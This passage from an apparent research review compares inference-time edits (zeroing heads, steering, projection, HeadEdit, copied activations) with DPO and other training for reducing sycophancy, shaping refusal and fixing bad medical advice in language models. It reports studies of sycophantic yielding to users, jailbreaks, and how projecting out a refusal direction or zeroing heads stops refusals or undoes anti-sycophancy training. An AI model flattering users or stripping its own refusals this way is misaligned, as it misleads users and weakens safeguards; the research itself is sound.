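Pandey removed heads that suppress sycophancy, then trained models to be less sycophantic, so the two interventions had opposite effects in Gemma. These experiments therefore do not show whether editing or training reduces sycophancy more. A fairer test would compare DPO with removing opinion heads, steering, and training only a few selected heads. Neither Pandey nor Chen and colleagues compared removing opinion heads with DPO on the same model and questions.

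### From Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3

Pandey finds a similar pattern in Meta's own training. Llama 3.3 has the same base weights as Llama 3.1 but different post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 39% | 3.5% |
| Heads on both lists | 57 of 72 | 51 of 72 |
| Sycophancy after projection ablation | 49.5% | 30.5% |

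Projection ablation multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.5 in Llama 3.1 and about 12 in Llama 3.3. The models' different starting rates do not explain this gap. Llama 3.3, the newer model, seems to rely more on the error signal when it disagrees with a user.

Pandey calls this a natural experiment, but Meta updated its post-training as a whole, so the fall in sycophancy could come from preference training, new examples to imitate or something else. The comparison also covers only one pair of models. The counts of 57 and 51 compare two tasks within each model, so they don't show that the same heads are responsible in both models. Even after projection ablation, Llama 3.3 was less sycophantic than the unedited Llama 3.1, so greater use of this signal is unlikely to account for the whole improvement.

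### Whether the surviving signal is a fault

According to Pandey, alignment training "masks but does not remove this circuit". A model needs to register errors to correct them, so the circuit's survival is not a failure, though Pandey's wording makes it sound like one. If DPO had erased the signal, the model could have become less sycophantic only by disagreeing more often with all users, including those who were right. The Llama comparison suggests a better outcome, in which the signal survives and has more influence on the answer.

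The toxicity results were different because the neurons that survived DPO in that case promote toxic words. For sycophancy, the closest counterpart to those neurons would be the opinion heads. Chen and colleagues looked for these heads in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and found that seven of its top ten were also in the chat version's top ten. The chat version's ten heads had more than twice the effect in the chat model that they had in the base model, while the answer-retrieval heads had hardly changed. Ordinary post-training had therefore strengthened the route by which a user's opinion reaches the answer.

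Neither study measured opinion heads before and after training against sycophancy. DPO might weaken these heads, or it might leave them unchanged and give the error signal enough influence to outweigh them. If the heads remain after training, that is not necessarily a fault, since an assistant has to register a user's opinion to respond to it.

The heads' survival would matter more if it made the training easy to undo. Pandey points out that anyone with access to a model's weights could zero the heads that register errors, although the jump to 81 per cent came from a Gemma model without the anti-sycophancy training. Pandey also suggests that some prompts might make a trained model sycophantic again, but does not test any.

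### When preference training increases sycophancy

In the same paper, Zephyr-7B, a chat model made from Mistral-7B using DPO, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original. Pandey cites this case as further evidence that the shared heads persist, because the correlation between head rankings barely changed (0.846 before and 0.848 after). Zephyr's training also included supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, so DPO may not have caused the whole increase.

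Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, isolated the DPO stage in OLMo-3-7B, a model with public training data and checkpoints. They asked 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly, then challenged each answer with 11 prompts and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The rate rose from 12 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 32 per cent after DPO.

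The preference data contained no obvious sycophancy. Of about 260,000 examples, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the preferred and rejected answers both did what the user asked. Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In almost half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic.

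The DPO loss helps explain how this difference could reach the trained model. DPO in effect rewards an answer $y$ according to how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the reference model. If model C writes all the preferred answers and model R all the rejected ones, the reward that best predicts the preferences is $\log\left(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\right)$, where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities the two models give the answer. Training therefore favours whatever makes an answer more typical of C than of R. If the two models also differ in how readily they yield to users, the trained model can pick up C's tendency even from text that contains no examples of yielding.

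To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The log of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in the models' sycophancy. Reversing the preferences had the most striking effect.

| Training of OLMo-3-7B | Sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12% |
| Official DPO stage | 32% |
| DPO with answers from the large model preferred | 35% |
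| DPO with answers from the small model preferred | 0.6% |

The training in the last row is unlikely to be a practical remedy, since it teaches the model to prefer the answers of a much weaker one. But training on the same prompts and answers produced either 35 or 0.6 per cent, depending on which answer was labelled as preferred.

Six other methods that train on preferred and rejected answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. Training the model to imitate only the preferred answers raised it less than half as much as DPO did. Removing up to 60,000 examples that a probe had linked to sycophancy had little effect, so the signal seems to be spread across much of the data.

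Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, dispute the broader claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They used three benchmarks to test OLMo 3 and two other open models at each stage of training. The table shows the change from supervised fine-tuning to the end of preference training, in percentage points. SmolLM3's preference training used a method related to DPO, and the other two models' used DPO.

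| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer under pressure | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Agreeing with a user's opinions | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Excessive validation in personal advice | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in four others. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training. This is good evidence that much of the behaviour arises before preference training, but the percentage understates how much a later stage can affect it. SmolLM3 agreed with users' opinions 91.8 per cent of the time before preference training, which left little room for an increase.

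The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic during preference training on all three benchmarks Yang and colleagues used, but by much less than the 20 points Blank and colleagues measured. The difference probably comes from the tests. OLMo 3 already gave up correct answers 60.5 per cent of the time before DPO on the benchmark closest to the one Blank and colleagues used, with mathematical and medical questions and increasingly forceful rebuttals.

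Both studies found that Tülu 3's official DPO stage slightly reduced yielding under pressure. Blank and colleagues then kept Tülu's prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the large and small Qwen models. After DPO on those pairs, Tülu's sycophancy was more than twice its level after supervised fine-tuning.

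## Wider inference-time edits compared with training

DPO lowered sycophancy in some models and raised it in others, so training does not reliably succeed where removing heads fails. Wider inference-time edits sometimes succeed in those cases. For example, changing the activations of more than half of a model's neurons reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did.

### Refusal: many heads, one direction

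*Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) found that zeroing up to 20 attention heads, chosen by where they attend, changed at most one refusal per model. Yet *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal depends on one direction in the residual stream.

A behaviour can be spread over many heads and still lie along one direction, because the heads' outputs add up. If $o_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $v$ is a vector of length 1 along the refusal direction, the heads together write

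$$c = \sum_h o_h \cdot v$$

along $v$. Suppose that 40 heads each write a vector of length 1, with a component of 0.25 along $v$, and that the model refuses whenever $c$ is above 4. In the intact model, $c$ is 10. Zeroing 20 heads lowers it to 5, and the model still refuses. Projecting $v$ out of the stream sets $c$ to 0, and the refusals stop.

The projection also removes less other information than zeroing whole heads does, because only a sixteenth of each head's output, measured by squared length, lies along $v$.

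Removing heads can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong ones. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, studied jailbreaks, in which text wrapped around a harmful request is meant to make a model comply. This text drew attention away from the request by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused, so attention patterns did not reveal which heads mattered.

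They then used simple measures, such as how much the size of a head's output changed, to pick candidate heads. They zeroed the candidates on one set of jailbreak prompts and selected those whose removal reduced compliance most. Zeroing the selected heads also reduced compliance on held-out prompts and left behaviour on harmless requests close to normal. Halving or increasing the heads' outputs had weak and inconsistent effects.

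This shows that removing a few heads chosen by their effect can change whether a model refuses. It is consistent with the failure to remove refusal, because these heads helped the model comply.

A threshold could explain why partial scaling did so little. For example, if complying leads refusing by 3 logits and the selected heads add 4 logits to that lead, halving their output still leaves complying ahead by 1, while zeroing it puts refusing ahead by 1. Zeroing may also disrupt later components by giving them unnatural input.

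Pushing a model towards refusal can damage its other abilities. In another informal 2026 experiment, adding a refusal direction to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B cut its accuracy on a set of MMLU questions from 35.5 to 16.5 per cent. Doubling the strength cut accuracy to zero. In a Gemma-2-9B trained the same way, accuracy stayed between 53 and 55 per cent.

### Copying activations from a better model

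Zeroing a head removes its output, whereas copying in the output of another model's head replaces it with something useful. An informal experiment posted on a forum in August 2026 used a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The experimenter ran the fine-tuned and original models on the same questions and copied the outputs of 17 heads from the original into the fine-tuned model.

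To choose the heads, the experimenter searched 784 heads and 224 blocks of MLP neurons. The experimenter tested promising components one at a time and added each to a growing set if it made medical answers safer without much change on school science questions. All 17 components in the final set were heads in layers 12 to 19. A language model that was not told which method had produced each answer then judged the answers to 36 new questions.

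| Model and intervention | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad model, unedited | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Outputs of 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe answers added to the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Instruction to give safe advice | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| Good model, unedited | 30 | 5 | 1 |

Copying a small set of heads worked far better than projecting out a single direction, the reverse of the pattern for refusal. One likely reason is that copying supplies an output suited to each question, while projection applies the same rule to all of them. The copied outputs also depend on the good model's computation in earlier layers. The comparison did not include zeroing the same 17 heads, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the choice of heads and how much from the copied content.

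Removing the direction helped somewhat, but adding it to the good model had little effect. On 15 questions, adding it reduced the good model's safe answers from 14 to 9, while adding a random direction of the same size reduced them to 12. The direction therefore accounted for part of the behaviour but was not enough to reproduce it.

The experiment used one training run and a small set of questions. A similar search on Llama-3.1-8B raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the good model, but only after the experimenter adjusted the search settings. The method also needs a good version of the model, so it is useful mainly when the fine-tuned version has learned something else worth keeping.

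Gautam and colleagues copied a whole residual-stream vector instead of individual head outputs. They first trained Gemma-3-4B with activation consistency training, which teaches a model to keep its internal activations the same whether or not a user suggests a wrong answer. Copying the trained model's activation at layer 26 into the original model corrected 78 per cent of the answers that training had corrected.

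That result shows that a single replacement can reproduce much of the effect of training. But the stream may already contain the answer by a late layer, so the replacement may have copied that answer rather than a general resistance to sycophancy. The replacement also used a different vector for each prompt, so a fixed steering vector might not work as well.

### Steering heads against sycophancy

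Steering does not need a second model. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, then replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They counted how often each model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

They trained linear probes to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic exchanges, then pushed activations away from the sycophantic side. They did this separately for the attention heads with the most accurate probes, for MLP outputs and for the residual stream.

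| Intervention | Correct answers abandoned, Gemma | Correct answers abandoned, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP outputs, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering heads worked best in both models and hardly changed the accuracy of their first answers. In Llama, a random direction produced about a third of the improvement, so some of it may come from disturbing the heads in any direction. The evidence for Gemma is weak. The reported percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, which would mean that Gemma switched away from 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it.

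The method also had smaller effects on other questions. On MMLU, steering lowered the rate from 52.0 to 44.4 per cent in Gemma and from 63.9 to 58.8 per cent in Llama. The instruction to stay truthful lowered Llama's rate slightly more than steering did, to 58.3 per cent. On ARC, a set of science questions, the rate fell by 0.9 points in Gemma and 6.7 in Llama.

A probe can detect sycophancy without finding a direction that controls it. In Gemma's residual stream, the best probe was 99.6 per cent accurate, but steering there did not help. The examples differed in the model's second answer, so some probes may have learned to detect an apology already in the text. Steering the residual stream also did worse than steering selected heads, even though the stream contains every head's output, so an edit that reaches more of a model's computation is not necessarily better.

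Genadi and colleagues also compared the sycophancy direction with one for truthfulness. Steering towards truthfulness made both answers more accurate but did not reduce the share of correct answers that Gemma abandoned. Making a model resist pressure may therefore require a different direction from making it more accurate.

### HeadEdit and DPO on the same pairs

*HeadEdit* compares an inference-time edit with training more directly, because it uses the same preference pairs for the edit and for DPO. The "head" in its name is the unembedding matrix, not an attention head.

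For each pair, HeadEdit subtracts the model's final-layer state on the preferred answer from its state on the rejected answer. It then finds up to eight directions that capture most of the variation in these differences. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, each with length 1 and at right angles to the others, the edit is

$$h' = h - \alpha V V^{\top} h$$

where $h$ is the final state after rescaling and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the state has a value of 3 along one of the directions, the edited value is 1.5 with $\alpha = 0.5$, 0 with $\alpha = 1$, and −3 with $\alpha = 2$.

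Later components can compensate for an ablation within the same run. HeadEdit avoids this obstacle because it acts after all the layers and the final rescaling. However, it changes only the first token of the answer. The unedited model generates the rest, so the edit works only if a different first token leads to a different answer.

The paper tested three tasks: calling a tool only when needed, answering harmless requests without answering unsafe ones, and keeping a correct answer when a user disputes it or suggests a false one. It compared HeadEdit with DPO using LoRA (small added matrices) and with other inference-time edits. One of these edits amplified up to eight attention heads, and another added one direction at one layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

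| Task and model | Unedited | Few heads | One direction | HeadEdit | LoRA-DPO | HeadEdit and LoRA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen3-4B | 57.0 | 56.7 | 57.0 | 66.1 | 59.2 | 66.4 |
| Tool use, Gemma-3-4B | 52.0 | 53.0 | 52.1 | 54.9 | 54.0 | 55.8 |
| Tool use, Llama-3.2-3B | 63.2 | 41.1 | 70.0 | 67.0 | 61.6 | 68.7 |
| Refusal, Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 69.1 | 69.7 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 68.6 |
| Refusal, Gemma-3-4B | 65.7 | 69.9 | 64.6 | 70.3 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
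| Refusal, Llama-3.2-3B | 85.1 | 84.4 | 85.2 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 85.7 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen3-4B | 37.8 | 40.2 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma-3-4B | 25.3 | 25.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 38.9 |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.2-3B | 42.7 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 49.4 | 61.0 | 58.5 |

HeadEdit was more accurate than DPO in five of the nine cases, including all three for tool use. DPO was more accurate in the other four, including all three for sycophancy, although its lead in Gemma was only about one question. Editing a few heads had almost no effect on sycophancy, which fits the pattern of wider edits working better. But that method amplified heads only at the end of the prompt, while the single direction acted throughout the answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of components edited.

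The two methods sometimes worked better together. Adding HeadEdit to a DPO-trained model improved accuracy in six cases, and in five of them the combination beat either method alone. The edit reused directions calculated from the original model, so it evidently corrected some of that model's errors that remained after DPO.

DPO and HeadEdit adjust the logits of different combinations of tokens. Measured by squared size, only 7 to 12 per cent of DPO's logit changes lay within the range of changes HeadEdit can make. But a prompt's position along HeadEdit's directions predicted 57 per cent of the variation in DPO's changes in Qwen and 43 per cent in Gemma, so both methods seem to respond to related information about the prompt.

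Side effects account for some of the differences in accuracy. On the refusal task, Llama answered nearly all harmless requests after DPO, but the share of unsafe requests it answered also rose, from 31.8 to 58.5 per cent. That share rose from 27.3 to 34.1 per cent in Gemma and fell from 29.5 to 25.0 per cent in Qwen. Judging by the accuracy figures, HeadEdit alone left it nearly unchanged in all three models.

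The training pairs were probably part of the problem. They came only from harmless requests, so none had a refusal as the preferred answer. A developer could add such pairs, but the experiment does not show how well DPO would then perform. The experiment also covered three values of $\beta$ but only one learning rate, so more tuning might have helped.

HeadEdit had side effects too. The reported rates imply that the edit reduced the share of necessary tool calls Qwen made from 99.7 per cent to about 81 per cent. The edit for sycophancy lowered Qwen's score on a mathematics test by 5.2 points, although it raised its score on a science test by 3.8. The paper does not report how DPO affected these scores. The sycophancy task included no cases in which the user was right, so it did not test whether the model could still accept a valid correction after either method.

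### Training only the located heads

Pinpoint tuning combines the search for important heads with fine-tuning. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*. They first find a small set of heads that strongly affect sycophancy, then train only those heads and freeze the rest of the model. For a weight $\theta_j$, each training step is

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\,m_j\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_j}$$

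where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $m_j$ is 1 for weights in the chosen heads and 0 elsewhere. They report that this reduces sycophancy with fewer side effects than fine-tuning the whole model.

Training a few heads can change a behaviour even when removing the same heads would not. Suppose ten heads each add 1 logit to agreeing with the user, and disagreeing has a score of 6. Removing three heads leaves agreement ahead by 7 to 6. If training made those three heads each subtract 1 logit instead, agreement would fall behind by 4 to 6, even though the other seven heads would still support it. Similarly, an edited fact can override an old one that the model still stores.

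The chosen heads need enough influence to outweigh the others, but they need not be the original source of the behaviour. In a study of fact editing, Hase and colleagues found that where facts seemed to be stored was a poor guide to where edits worked, which is a reason for caution here. Training the same number of randomly chosen heads would show whether locating the heads first makes a difference.

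Gautam and colleagues also provide evidence that training need not change every kind of component. They trained Gemma-3-4B to give its MLP neurons similar activations with and without a user's wrong suggestion, but froze the MLP weights and trained only small additions to the attention layers. The model's bias towards the suggested answer fell from 53.2 to 3.6 percentage points. When they trained only two of the four attention matrices in each layer, the bias fell to 7.0 points. Both versions adjusted attention in every layer, so they restricted training much less than pinpoint tuning does.

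### Effects and practical costs

Prompting is the simplest alternative to all of these methods. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, ranks prompting first, fine-tuning second and steering behind both. It tests whether a method can make a model include a chosen concept in its answers, a different problem from suppressing an unwanted behaviour. In the results above, prompting worked better than removing a direction against bad medical advice, but worse than steering heads against Llama's sycophancy on the main test. The ranking depends on the task and on what the prompt contains.

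Training methods vary in their effects as much as edits do. Across five models, Gautam and colleagues found that training models to match residual-stream activations reduced one measure of sycophancy to 4 per cent of its original level, while training them to reproduce their answers to clean prompts reduced it only to 78 per cent. But matching answers reduced Gemma-3-27B's expressions of distress after repeated rejection, while matching activations made them worse.

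Training that succeeds on one task can have side effects on another. Matching answers reduced the share of highly distressed replies at the twentieth turn from 62 per cent to zero on ordinary requests. But the trained model followed harmful personas more readily when their biographical details came after the question, and its average safety score on that test fell from 77.8 to 48.0 out of 100. When the details came before the question, the score rose from 52.6 to 62.5.

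The table summarises the main methods. The effects come from different tasks and models, so the rows do not form a ranking.

| Method | Effect | Side effects | Data needed | Running cost | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing a few heads | Ranges from almost none to most of the behaviour | Removes the heads' other functions | Prompts for finding and testing heads | No extra cost | Restore the heads' outputs |
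| Removing one direction | Strong for refusal, partial for bad medical advice | Affects other behaviours that use the direction | Examples with and without the behaviour | Small calculation at each edited layer | Stop the projection |
| Steering selected heads | Sycophancy down 6 points in Gemma and 27 in Llama | Little change in first-answer accuracy | Labelled examples for probes | Small addition at each head | Stop adding the vectors |
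| Copying head outputs | Safe medical answers up from 3 to 27 of 36 | No loss on easy science questions | Test questions and a good version of the model | Both models must run | Stop copying |
| HeadEdit | Accuracy up 2 to 11 points in all nine cases | Fewer necessary tool calls; mixed effects on reasoning tests | Gains from 50 pairs, steadier with 400 to 550 | Speed close to the unedited model | Switch off the edit |
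| Pinpoint tuning | Reduced sycophancy | Reportedly fewer than full fine-tuning | Training examples and prompts for locating heads | No extra cost after training | Restore the heads' old weights |
| LoRA-DPO | Accuracy up 2 to 18 points in seven cases, down in two | More unsafe answers in two of three models | Preference pairs | No extra cost after merging | Remove the adapter or restore the old weights |

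Training can take little computation when the dataset is small. For a separate test of harmful personas, Gautam and colleagues trained a compressed 27-billion-parameter model on 400 examples in about 12 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Finding a good inference-time edit requires no training, but it also takes computation. The HeadEdit experiments covered about 25 to 36 settings for each of the main inference-time methods, and the search for medical-advice heads involved testing many components before any were copied.

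Inference-time edits are easy to switch off, which helps a developer who discovers a side effect. But anyone who runs the stored weights without the editing code gets the original behaviour. A developer who publishes the weights would have to build the edit into them. This is simple for zeroed heads but harder for HeadEdit, because HeadEdit acts only on the first token of an answer.
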